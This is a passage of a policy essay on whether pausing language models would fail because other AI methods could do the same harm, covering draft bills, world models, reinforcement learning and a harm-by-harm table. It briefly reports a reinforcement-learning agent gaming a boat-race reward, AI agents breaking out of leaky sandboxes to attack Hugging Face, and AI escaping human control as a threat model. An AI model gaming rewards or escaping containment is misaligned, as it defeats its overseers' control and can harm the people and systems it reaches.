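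The bills of 2026 mostly describe AI abilities by the harm they could cause. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two congressmen introduced in July, covers systems "that can cause catastrophic harm", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Developers would have to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", and the government could order a shutdown, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Senator John Kennedy planned a similar measure in September, although senators in both parties expected no AI bill to move soon, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. A kill switch stops a model that is already running, but neither proposal would stop anyone from training new ones.

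The FRONTIER Act is more exact about harm, defining catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. Any technique might cause such an incident, but the bill applies the definition only to models that already meet its conditions on compute and generality.

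The SAFE AI Act, still an outline and a discussion draft, comes closer to a pause. Its sponsors want "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That would halt a particular model rather than a class. But Hashim and colleagues also quote a passage that would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". A bound of zero would amount to a pause on improving frontier models by any method. They add that the bill could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the emergency powers would take effect almost immediately.

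A system's general ability is a poor guide to whether it is dangerous in a narrow field. The toxic-molecule program could not have answered a single exam question, so an ability test would cover it only if the test specified chemistry.

### The use

A rule can instead forbid or restrict a particular use of AI, whatever method the system relies on. The AI Act classes systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications" as high-risk, so their makers must meet extra requirements. The Act also permanently bans some uses, including most attempts "to infer emotions" of people at work or school, and some cities have banned police use of facial recognition. These rules are not pauses, but a government could use similar wording to suspend a use for a year.

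When harm comes from models already released, a rule on how AI is used covers substitutes better than any other kind of rule. A rule on filtering job applications with AI would still apply if an employer switched to an older program that had learned from past hiring decisions. A program that follows only rules written by a person would fall outside the European definition of AI, however unfair those rules were. A rule on use can also be broader than necessary, since it restricts simple, reliable programs along with erratic ones.

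Such a rule would not restrict training. Companies could go on building more capable models and use them internally for anything the rule did not name. The June federal draft shows how hard it is to separate development from use. For three years, it would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models while leaving them free to regulate use. The Future of Privacy Forum expected problems with rules that affect both, such as a chatbot law that forces a company to change how it trains its model.

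### The company or the building

SB 53 places its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act defines a "large frontier developer" as one that, over three years, has more than $50 million in revenue and spends at least $1 billion on AI development. Neither text uses size to decide who must stop training. A pause that did would exempt university groups and small companies, but also well-funded start-ups. A company such as AMI could spend a billion dollars on world models and stay outside the FRONTIER Act's definition until its revenue passed $50 million. Companies developing a new method often have investors long before they have customers, so a revenue test would leave open the route predicted in the objection.

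Other rules apply to data centers. An earlier Senate bill, published on GovInfo, defined a "covered data center" as "a set of physically co-located machines" with a computing capacity of 10^20 operations, presumably per second, which is roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips. Running at 40% of its theoretical speed, a site just under the limit could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 29 days, so a pause that covered only larger sites would allow runs that meet California's threshold. Developers can also split a run between buildings, as Google did when it trained Gemini Ultra in 2023.

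The proposals to stop construction are real pauses. Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres in December 2025, and the caption to a video with Baeza Garcia's article refers to a "one year ban on AI construction" by New York's governor, Kathy Hochul. A halt to building applies whatever AI method is used, so it is hard to avoid by switching methods. But developers could still train anything in existing data centres, and the halt would also delay sites for running finished models, forecasting weather or storing hospital records.

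### Eight hard cases

Comparing the six tests requires fixed wording. Suppose six alternative pauses, each with a single rule:

- Technique: nobody may train a transformer to predict the next token of text.
- Output: nobody may train a model that generates written or spoken language.
- Compute: nobody may use more than 10^25 FLOP to train any model.
- Ability: nobody may train a model likely to beat GPT-4 across a broad range of tasks.
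- Use: nobody may use AI to filter job applications.
- Facility: nobody may train a model at a site capable of more than 10^20 operations per second.

Most of the eight systems that test these rules already exist. Mamba (2023) is a language model design that does not use a transformer. A transformer looks back over all the earlier tokens each time it adds one, while Mamba updates a fixed-size summary of them. LLaDA (2025) generates text by diffusion, starting with blanks and filling them in over several passes, in no fixed order. Its network is a transformer, but it does not predict the next token.

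The video world model might be DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025), which turns a written description into a scene that a user can move around in. AlphaZero can represent game-playing agents. Evo 2, a genome model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, predicts the next letter of DNA. Google DeepMind built RT-2 in 2023 by training a model that answers questions about images to write robot movements as strings of numbers.

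The last two cases are ways of getting more out of existing language models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published small models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples from its large model R1. A company can also give an unchanged model more computing time per answer, for instance by letting it reason for longer or by generating a hundred answers and picking the best.

| System | Technique | Output | Compute | Ability | Use | Facility |
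|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without a transformer | No | Yes | If large | If good enough | If used for hiring | If trained there |
| Text model built by diffusion | No | Yes | If large | If good enough | If used for hiring | If trained there |
| Video world model | No | No | If large | Unclear | No | If trained there |
| Game-playing agent | No | No | If large | No | No | If trained there |
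| Protein or genome model | No | No | If large | No | No | If trained there |
| Robot model containing a language model | Partly | Unclear | If large | Unclear | No | If trained there |
| Small model trained on a larger one's outputs | Yes | Yes | Rarely | If good enough | If used for hiring | If trained there |
| Existing model, more computing per answer | No | No | No | No | If used for hiring | No |

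The technique rule does not cover the two kinds of model most similar to an ordinary language model, which can learn from the same text and do the same work. The compute rule applies to them as it does to any other large model, including world models and game-playing agents. A pause presented to the public as covering language models could therefore stop much other deep learning if its drafters defined it by compute, or let near-copies of ChatGPT continue if they named the transformer.

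The robot model is hard to classify because its developers train it in stages. The technique rule would stop them from training a new language model for it, but might not stop them from teaching an existing one to move an arm. Whether strings of numbers that represent movements count as "written language" is a legal question. Only the compute rule gives a reasonably clear answer, provided it includes the compute used in the original training, as SB 53 does.

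The small model falls well below the compute rule's threshold. One of DeepSeek's had 32 billion parameters and started from a model that Alibaba had trained on about 18 trillion tokens, using roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the 800,000 examples averaged 10,000 tokens each, training on them once added about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of that. The AI Act also counts the computing used to generate training data, but R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so writing the examples would add only about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. The FRONTIER Act's formula leaves out the much larger amount of computing used to train R1 itself, without which the examples would not exist. A pause on new large models would eventually limit this kind of copying, because a small model usually learns from a stronger one, but developers could keep copying the large models they already had.

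Using more computing per answer escapes every rule in the table except the one on use, because it involves no training. A model with 10^11 parameters needs about 2 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens, which takes an H100 half a second at its practical rate. Writing a hundred versions takes under a minute and adds nothing to the training total. Ansari (2026) reviewed the European, American and British thresholds in *Beyond Training* and found that none covers the computing used to produce answers. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 when it can try repeatedly. This works only for tasks where a person or program can recognise the best answer. Ansari still considers training thresholds useful as a first filter. A moratorium on use could close this gap, but a moratorium on training would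 leave people free to use existing language models this way.

### Joining the tests together

Most real texts combine two or more tests, and joining them with "and" covers fewer systems than joining them with "or". SB 53 requires high compute *and* generality. Adding its "foundation model" conditions to the compute rule in the table would exempt the game-playing agent and probably the genome model, but not a broadly trained world model. Also requiring language output would exempt the world model.

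By contrast, a general system counted under PauseAI's 2024 criteria if it met any one of them: parameters, compute or ability. The ability test covers an efficient model such as Llama 3.3, and the compute test covers a very large general world model even if it could not take an exam. The exemption for narrow systems excludes the genome model.

The premise that a pause covers only language models therefore holds if the rule names their technique or requires language output, but it is false if the rule counts only compute and mostly false if the rule also tests for generality. Most other kinds of model are still too small for either compute rule to cover, though the gap is not always wide. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which implies about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. That is between a fifth and a quarter of the 10^25 threshold, so a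 successor five times as large would exceed it.

This matters for the objection because a compute rule would also cover other methods as developers scaled them up. If a pause sent money and chips into world models, developers would train larger ones, and the largest would reach the threshold that had stopped the language models. The rule would fail against a method that reached dangerous abilities with, say, a hundredth of the compute, so a critic of a compute-based pause has to name such a method.

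## Whether other methods could do what language models do

The survival of other methods is an objection to pausing language models only if at least one of those methods could do the same damage. Some alternatives can already do what language models do, but they are so similar that most people would call them language models too. Specialised models beat language models at one job, such as forecasting the weather, but can do nothing else. A few well-funded companies hope to reach general intelligence by other methods, but their demonstrations so far have mostly involved games, simulated scenes and robot arms.

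### Language models with another design

A transformer has to keep a record of each earlier token to look back at it. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, these records take up about 131 kilobytes per token, or 13 gigabytes after 100,000 tokens. A state-space model such as Mamba keeps a fixed-size summary instead, so a long document needs no more memory than a short one, but the summary leaves out some of the earlier text.

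Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia measured that drawback in 2024. They trained both designs at 8 billion parameters on the same data, up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The state-space models matched or beat the transformer on many standard tests, but did worse when they had to copy something exactly from earlier in the text, such as a number from a long phone book. The team then built a hybrid in which only about 7% of the layers could look back over every token. It beat the transformer on all twelve standard tests, by 2.65 points on average, and the team predicted it could generate text up to eight times faster. In 2025 IBM, Nvidia, Alibaba and Tencent released language models that mix the two designs in a similar way.

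Text diffusion models are less mature. LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 65.9% on the MMLU exam after training on less than a sixth as much text as the Llama 3 model of the same size, which scored 65.4%. In May 2025 Google showed an experimental diffusion model that wrote nearly 1,500 tokens a second. It roughly equalled one of the company's small Gemini models at programming, but scored 40% on graduate-level science questions, compared with the Gemini model's 57%.

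These comparisons all involve small models. The companies with the strongest models publish few details of their designs, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the standard transformer those models retain. Still, the hybrids are good enough that a pause forbidding only transformers would fail almost immediately, and they would bring the same dangers as other language models. Their existence is therefore an objection only to how such a rule is worded.

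### Models built for one job

In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 scored a median of 92.4 out of 100 in a biennial contest for predicting protein shapes. The organisers considered a score of about 90 comparable to laboratory measurement. In 2023 DeepMind's weather model, GraphCast, was more accurate than Europe's leading conventional forecasting system on 90% of 1,380 measures. It has only 37 million parameters and produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip. AlphaZero lost six of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, then the strongest conventional program. By comparison, the former world champion Magnus Carlsen guessed that the winner of an August 2025 chess tournament between general language models was about as good as a casual club player.

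A language model can use any of these programs as a tool, so people often use the two together. But making a specialised model bigger does not make it general. A larger AlphaFold might predict the shapes of more molecules more accurately, but nobody expects it to write software. Such models can therefore support the objection only for harms in their own fields.

### World models

The companies trying to replace language models altogether mostly work on world models. LeCun wants a model that lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). Fei-Fei Li, the computer vision researcher who founded World Labs, describes a world model as learning the structure of space and time, for instance how a garden looks from an angle no camera has recorded.

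*National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026) distinguishes two ways of building a world model. In one, a generative model produces the next frame of video in response to an action. DeepMind's Genie 3 works this way, and another DeepMind system, SIMA 2, has followed instructions and completed tasks inside scenes that Genie 3 had just generated. The driverless car company Wayve found that its generative model improved predictably with more data and compute, much as language models do.

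LeCun prefers the other way, which he calls a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. During training, the developers hide part of a video and the network predicts a compressed description of the missing part. Because it doesn't have to predict every pixel, it can ignore a ball's colour and predict where the ball will land. In early tests, this reduced the training data needed by a factor of 1.5 to 6. After training on a large amount of ordinary video, Meta's V-JEPA 2 needed only 62 hours of robot recordings to learn to plan how to move unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar rooms.

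Progress on robot control has been quick since then. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trained the description of the world and the choice of actions together instead of one after the other. Compared with earlier JEPA models, success rose from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks where the robot has to touch or push things, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks. Planning was also 32 times faster. The system still fails more than half of the long tasks, and all the tasks tested are far narrower than what an office worker asks of a chatbot.

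Generative models have trouble with physics. Tran cites an analysis of leading models for driving and robotics in which cars swerved for no reason and objects passed through barriers. None of the models averaged more than 3 out of 4 on the researchers' safety criteria. In a separate test of video generators, visual realism had almost no relation to how well the videos obeyed the laws of physics. Small mistakes also build up because the model uses each prediction to make the next. Silicons and Studio's *Right Once Drift Wrong*, a newsletter article, describes every model released so far as drifting away from the world it represents almost from the start. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) calls current JEPA models brittle.

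Investors have paid for the research anyway. The table lists some recent funding rounds. The figures for AMI and World Labs come from Silicons and Studio, those for Runway, Luma and General Intuition from The Deep View, and those for Odyssey from The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026). The figures for Ineffable, which is not a world-model company, come from Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026).

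| Company | Approach | Raised in the round | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | Reinforcement learning | $1.1 billion | $5 billion |
| AMI Labs | JEPA world models | $1.03 billion | $3.5 billion before the round |
| World Labs | Generative world models | $1 billion | About $5 billion |
| Luma | Video and reasoning models | $900 million | $4 billion |
| General Intuition | Models of space and time | $320 million | $2.3 billion |
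| Runway | Video models as world models | $315 million | $5.3 billion |
| Odyssey ML | Simulating the physical world | €267 million | Not given |

The six rounds in dollars total about $4.7 billion. Anthropic raised $13 billion in a single round in September 2025, so the rivals are still small next to the companies they want to replace. Large companies also build world models. Olson (2026) pointed out in *ChatGPT and Claude?* that Nvidia, Alibaba and Tencent each released one within two weeks in April 2026. Fortune (2026) noted that the near-term uses of world models are less obvious than those of AI coding tools. Much of the money is therefore a bet on research that may take years.

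### Learning from experience, and copying the brain

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Several of his new colleagues worked with him on AlphaStar, which in 2019 could beat top players of the strategy game StarCraft II. In 2025 Junhyuk Oh, who now runs reinforcement learning at Ineffable, published work with Silver and others in which a computer searched for a new learning rule by testing candidates on many simulated agents. The rule it found beat every rule designed by people on a standard set of Atari games.

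AlphaZero is the best evidence for Silver's approach. It learned from its own games, so human knowledge did not limit it. But few real tasks offer the clear score and easy practice of a game. Nobody has an agreed score for running a hospital well, and an agent that learned by trial and error there would harm patients. Silver's approach needs either rewards for everyday tasks or simulations good enough to practise in, which is one reason world models matter to it too.

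Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, started Oak Lab in 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises their view that the world is far more complicated than any simulator, so an agent has to keep learning for as long as it operates. Sutton puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. A neural network tends to lose what it learned before when it learns something new, a problem Sutton considers "totally curable". *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Oak Lab wants an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. That is roughly what a human brain uses, and about a thirty-fifth of the power of one H100 chip.

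Other researchers copy the brain's structure more directly, but with weaker results. In 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, released a model with 27 million parameters and two connected parts, one slow and one fast, inspired by the different speeds at which the brain processes information. It scored 40% on a set of visual puzzles that much larger language models had done poorly on. The organisation that runs the puzzles then tested the model on hidden examples, and it scored 32%. The organisation also found that the two-part structure had contributed little, as an ordinary transformer of the same size did almost as well with the same training procedure.

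### LeCun's case against language models

One of LeCun's reasons for calling language models a dead end is that text contains too little information about the world. Dina reports his comparison with a four-year-old, and he has given figures for it in other talks. A large model might train on 3 × 10^13 tokens of about 3 bytes each, or roughly 10^14 bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and receives about 2 million bytes a second through the optic nerves, which comes to 16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10^6 ≈ 10^14 bytes. So by the age of four, a child has seen about as much data as nearly all the text on the public internet contains.

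The number of bytes people take in is a poor measure of what they learn, because one moment of vision is almost the same as the next, while a page of a physics textbook summarises centuries of observation. Children blind from birth also learn to reason perfectly well. Developers already train their main models on images and often video, so the comparison with text alone is a little out of date.

LeCun has also argued for years that mistakes accumulate. If a model has a chance *e* of making a mistake at each token and can't correct any, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With one mistake per thousand tokens, a 1,000-token answer is right 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer almost never. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that models cannot notice and fix their mistakes, and developers have trained them to do so since 2024. METR, a nonprofit that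 measures AI abilities, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the best public models complete about half of checkable tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. A model working on such a task writes far more than 10,000 tokens. The same calculation applies to world models that build each prediction on the last, and LeCun's answer for them is to predict only what matters.

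LeCun's remaining argument is about the physical world. A robot has to predict what will happen if it pushes a cup, and he doubts that any amount of text can teach it that. According to Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, he also told a computer vision conference in September 2026 that predicting every pixel is the wrong way to learn it. Household robots are still clumsy, which fits his view.

Results from 2026 are hard to reconcile with the broader claim that language models lead nowhere. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described how Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP that November. This central conjecture about the limits of computation had been open since the late 1970s. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reported that AI systems took the top two places in a forecasting contest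 open to people. No world model or game-playing agent has a comparable record in mathematics, software or forecasting. LeCun says that current AI mostly repeats what people know, but he makes large exceptions for mathematics and software.

The dangers that most worry supporters of a pause do not depend on physical skills such as picking up a cup. AI agents can break into computers and speed up AI research without leaving a data centre. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, LeCun blamed people. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were doing what they had been asked to do and that the "sandboxes", the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He considers such incidents "totally preventable". He may be right, but an accident that better engineering would have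 prevented still shows what the technology can do. LeCun's evidence supports the view that language models will not be the last important kind of AI, but it gives little support to Goertzel's stronger suggestion that pausing them would stop nothing dangerous.

### "New Paradigms Won't Save You" and its critics

In his essay, Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that language models can never become AGI, and asks how different their successor would have to be. He arranges the history of AI as a family tree, from the neural networks of the 1950s, through deep learning and the transformer, to chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and the step-by-step reasoning models that followed. Any future AGI would share an ancestor with today's chatbots, and the question is how far back. Alexander expects it to use neural networks, because the brain is a neural network, and probably deep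 learning. LeCun agrees about deep learning but thinks the field went wrong with language models. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else.

The rule of thumb that gives a 25% chance of a discovery as big as the transformer within three years puts the median wait for one at nine years. For a discovery as big as deep learning, the median is sixteen years. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* therefore concludes that rejecting language models as a route to AGI is no reason to think AGI is far off, which supports the objection to a pause.

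The estimate depends on the assumption that one discovery is enough. If AGI needs two independent discoveries of that size, and researchers can look for both at once, the chance of making both within three years is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. Within nine years it is 25%. Nobody knows how many more discoveries AGI needs, if any.

Readers on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, argued mostly about continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after release. Developers normally freeze a model's parameters before releasing it, so using the model does not change them. One reader cited Steven Byrnes's argument that a system trained by imitating people cannot become one that keeps learning by itself. Another replied that language models have not relied on imitation alone for some time, because developers also train them on problems with checkable answers. That reader thought the obstacle was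 mainly practical and economic. One commenter argued that continual learning needs a different architecture and that more training of either kind cannot substitute for it. The same commenter saw little point in adding continual learning to the largest models yet, because companies replace them every few months and customers whose copies had learned on the job would have to start again after each upgrade.

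If continual learning does need a different architecture, it is an ability that language models lack and a rival method might have. Sutton's company is trying to build it. But continual learning would have to be efficient to be much use. As another commenter pointed out, an agent that learned a hundred times more slowly than a person would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task that a person could learn from five or ten.

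Several readers doubted that AGI was the right threshold. An AI that can do most office work will change society even if it cannot write a good novel, and one that can do AI research may not need to be good at anything else. Another commenter wrote that current AIs "are no longer LLMs", given how much else has gone into their training. On that view, the products that a pause on language models would cover already use the new paradigm.

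### Harm by harm

Several familiar harms need dividing, because other methods could cause one part of them and not another.

| Harm | Could a method other than language models cause it? | Which method |
|---|---|---|
| Fake faces and voices | Now | Image, video and voice generators |
| Mass-produced text and chat scams | Only a close substitute could | State-space and diffusion text models |
| Hacking software | Partly, now | Automatic bug finders, self-spreading malware |
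| Sabotaging industrial plants | Speculative | World models trained on plant data |
| Designing dangerous molecules or organisms | Now, for experts | Protein, genome and chemistry models |
| Guiding beginners towards a weapon | Only a close substitute could | State-space and diffusion text models |
| Surveillance by camera | Now | Face and number-plate recognition |
| Loss of manual and driving jobs | Now and soon | Robots, driverless vehicles |
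| Loss of office jobs | In part, now | Conventional business software |
| Loss of human control | Speculative | Reinforcement-learning agents, world models |

**Disinformation and fraud.** In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with what seemed to be senior colleagues. Criminals had faked their faces and voices. A pause that covered only text would leave face and voice generators available. But a scam that depends on weeks of friendly messages to thousands of victims needs a person or a program to write them. Before chatbots, criminals hired people to do it.

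**Cyberattack.** Malware did serious damage long before language models. NotPetya, which spread through company networks in 2017, cost about $10 billion by the White House's estimate. In a 2016 contest held by DARPA, the American defence research agency, seven programs that weren't language models found and repaired software flaws without human help. Such tools work well on certain kinds of flaw, but they can't read documentation, infer what a programmer intended and plan an intrusion from start to finish. Another AI method that could do all this would have to understand computer code, so it would probably count as a language model under a rule based on output.

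According to Tran, attackers of power stations and factories often find it easier to get into a control system than to work out how to cause a particular physical effect, which has sometimes taken governments years. A world model trained on data from similar plants might shorten that work. The attacker would still need to study the target. LeCun, whose company wants to model jet engines and steel mills, has said that no existing technique can model such a system completely.

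**Biological misuse.** In September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used the Evo genome models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses are harmless to people, and Evo's training data excluded viruses that infect humans and other animals. A month later Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft showed that protein design tools could rewrite known toxins so that many went undetected by the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders. The suppliers have since updated the software. In both cases the researchers were experts with access to a laboratory. A beginner would not know what to do with a sequence from a specialised model, but a chatbot can explain the next step and suggest why the last one failed. So a pause on language models would mostly reduce the danger from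 beginners and leave the danger from experts.

Police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams in January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT was released, because a face recognition program had wrongly matched him to a shoplifter on video. For surveillance, language models add the ability to read and summarise millions of private messages, which used to take a large staff. A pause on training would not remove this ability from governments that already have a capable model.

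**Job loss.** Between 1990 and 2007, each additional industrial robot per thousand American workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points, according to the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Better world models could extend automation to warehouses, kitchens and lorries. Office work is harder to automate without language models because so much of it is reading and writing. Conventional software has replaced many clerks, but only where someone could break the job into fixed steps.

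**Loss of human control.** In 2016 OpenAI trained a reinforcement-learning agent on a boat-racing game, and instead of finishing the race it circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points. Learning by reward can produce unwanted behaviour in any kind of system. This agent was harmless because it could only steer a boat in a game. To escape human control, a system would need broad abilities and some understanding of people and computers, and in late 2026 only systems built on language models come close. Silver's company is trying to build a superintelligence without starting from a language model. If it succeeds, a method other than language models could cause this harm too, but there is no public sign yet that the company is close.

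Tran adds a military harm that critics of language models seldom discuss. Many drones lose their way when an enemy jams their satellite navigation. A world model could let a drone navigate with only its own sensors. World models could also help a country with few test sites simulate new weapons, although the country would still have to test them. Language models contribute little to either use, so pausing them would make almost no difference.

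Cameras, robots and drones already use the other methods, so a pause would leave the harms from them roughly unchanged. This limits what a pause can achieve, but it is leakage only if the pause pushes more effort into those methods. Leakage would matter most for loss of control, but there the premise that other methods could do what language models do depends on systems that nobody has built.

### How separate the rivals are

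Most of the rivals to language models are less separate from them than the objection assumes. *Atlas* (World Labs, 2026) describes the world model that the company released in September 2026 as a transformer trained on text, images, video and three-dimensional data. The company found that the model improved with more training compute and expects that to continue. Silver's company also needs ordinary AI hardware. *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips through Google Cloud. A limit on large training runs or on the supply of chips would apply to both companies. The clearest exception is Sutton's 20-watt learner, which is still only a goal.

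Many rival methods also contain a language model. SIMA 2 uses Gemini to understand instructions and reason about them. Researchers connect V-JEPA 2 to a language model so it can answer questions about a video. Even some brain-inspired systems start from a language model. In 2025 a Chinese team built SpikingBrain by converting one of Alibaba's language models to use artificial neurons that send occasional pulses, as real neurons do.

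How much a pause would slow these hybrids depends on what it forbids. A company that needs a language model only to take instructions for a robot can use an existing one, so a halt to training might slow it very little. The halt would do more to slow a company that relies on each new language model to reason better than the last, or to write the code for its research. A pause on using language models would affect both companies at once.

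## Whether money, chips and researchers would move

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks a pause on very large training runs would probably do harm, because he expects dangerous AI to come from something other than language models. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, written in April 2023 soon after the open letter, he sorts the possible routes to transformative AI (AI that would radically change the world) into six groups, A to F, and judges the pause separately for each. *Summaries of top forum posts (24th − 30th April 2023)* (2023) paraphrased the range as a language model, something similar to one or involving one, or a quite different algorithm.

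| Route | What it covers | How likely Byrnes thinks it is | His verdict on the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Language models | Unlikely | Probably good |
| C | A broad group of systems related to language models | Unlikely, though he is nervous about ruling it out | Maybe good |
| D, E and F | Quite different algorithms, including (in E) brain-like networks that are not "deep" | E is the most likely, F negligible | Probably counterproductive |

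His opposition to the pause follows from the third column, where his view is unusual. He wrote that he seemed to be the only full-time researcher on AI catastrophe who treats group E as the most likely. Someone who accepts all his verdicts but expects language models to get there first should want the pause.

In June 2026 Byrnes added a note saying that he basically stood by the essay but regretted the word "plateau". He pointed out that each new chess engine easily beats the one before, yet chess engines won't take over the world. Language models might likewise keep improving at some things and stay bad at others that matter more. This version of his view is easier to reconcile with the mathematical proofs of 2026 but harder to test.

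Byrnes thinks the missing ideas would need little hardware. He estimates that a human brain does fewer operations per second than one good AI chip. Twenty years of learning, even at an H100's full theoretical speed, would take about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a sixteenth of the 10^25 threshold in some proposals. If he is right, chips would hardly need to move, and a few researchers with the right idea would be enough. A rule about large training runs would not cover their work.

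### Scaling against new ideas

Byrnes argues that scaling and algorithmic progress "are currently trading off against each other", so a rule against scaling would speed up the search for better algorithms. He gave two reasons in the discussion under the essay. The first is that very large training runs may distract a laboratory from new ideas. The second is that if nobody may build larger models, reaching the cutting edge costs less, so a wider range of companies and researchers can get there, and they have to compete on algorithms rather than size.

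He also listed three reasons to expect the opposite:

- Coding and research assistants would be worse than they would otherwise have become.
- Perhaps researchers can only find better algorithms by doing many runs at GPT-4's scale or above and seeing what happens.
- A pause might cut the profits that companies would otherwise put back into research.

He also considered political effects. A pause would be practice for a later one, and one policy success tends to make the next easier. But if nothing frightening turned up, people might remember the pause as an overreaction and resist another. He acknowledged that he might be wrong about language models. On balance, he expected a pause to produce more algorithmic progress, though without "great confidence".

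One reader expected better language models to speed up research of every kind. Byrnes replied that they might disagree about how useful language-model assistants were. He put them in the same class as programming libraries and Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The reader answered that plenty of people were probably working on algorithms already, even if companies didn't talk about it, so a pause would not add much effort. The reader was more worried about the assistants, because a tool that speeds up research also speeds up the making of better tools, and those gains compound.

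Byrnes's comparison with Stack Overflow was fair in April 2023, but it is badly out of date. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that the vast majority of people he meets at frontier laboratories now write code entirely through AI systems. These people are among the heaviest users, but even allowing generously for that, AI coding tools now help much more than a better website would. Byrnes gave this factor the least weight, but it has grown a great deal and counts against his conclusion.

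In another exchange under the essay, a reader asked how a few missing insights could matter so much when a huge number of people were already looking for them. Byrnes replied that insights don't appear as soon as people look. Judea Pearl published belief propagation, a method for reasoning about linked probabilities, in 1982, and Byrnes could see no obvious reason why nobody had published it in 1962. He added that researchers had known for decades that flexible planning, from broad goals down to small steps, was important in human thought, and still couldn't get it to work well in AI. His examples help explain why a dangerous method might still be undiscovered. They also give reason to doubt that having more people look for it would produce it on any particular schedule.

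### Crowding out

If language models draw effort away from a more dangerous kind of AI, there is a case for selling more of them. One forum writer imagined an economy with 26 tasks, ordered from easy to hard. Language models can learn the first 17 but never the last nine, which need a new and more dangerous method. Once language models do the first 17 cheaply, an inventor of the new method can expect to earn money only from the last nine. The writer compared promoting language models for this reason to making QWERTY the standard keyboard so that everyone types a little slower, and suggested taxing basic AI research while treating applications more leniently.

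François Chollet has described the same effect as a loss. He designed the visual puzzles on which Sapient's brain-inspired model scored 32%, and he doubts that language models lead to general intelligence. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he estimated that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. He blamed the rush into language models, which left little attention for anything else, and the fact that the leading laboratories had stopped publishing openly. People who fear AGI might welcome that delay, and so might see a pause that ended the rush as harmful.

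A pause on training large language models would only partly stop them from crowding out other methods. It would free engineers to work on alternatives, but companies could keep selling their existing models, so a new method would still have to make money from tasks those models don't already do. A moratorium on use would open up all the tasks, giving investors more reason to back a rival method.

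The argument also assumes that the number of people working on AI stays about the same. Suppose a field of 100 researchers has 30 working on language models and 70 on everything else. A boom then brings in 400 more and raises the share working on language models to 80%. Everything else now has 100 people, up from 70. The writer of the alphabet example noted that commercial success might create enough excitement to draw in scientists from other fields. The funding of rivals also suggests this, since LeCun, Silver and Fei-Fei Li each raised about a billion dollars at the height of the boom. Chollet's estimate is one man's guess about how things would otherwise have gone, and he would have liked more people to work on his own approach.

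One reply in the forum discussion was that the leading laboratories want AGI for its own sake, so they would not settle for selling chatbots even if that paid well. Another was that language models need only a few additions, such as memory and the ability to set their own goals, to become dangerous agents. If so, money spent on improving language models would lead to such agents sooner.

### What language models give to other research

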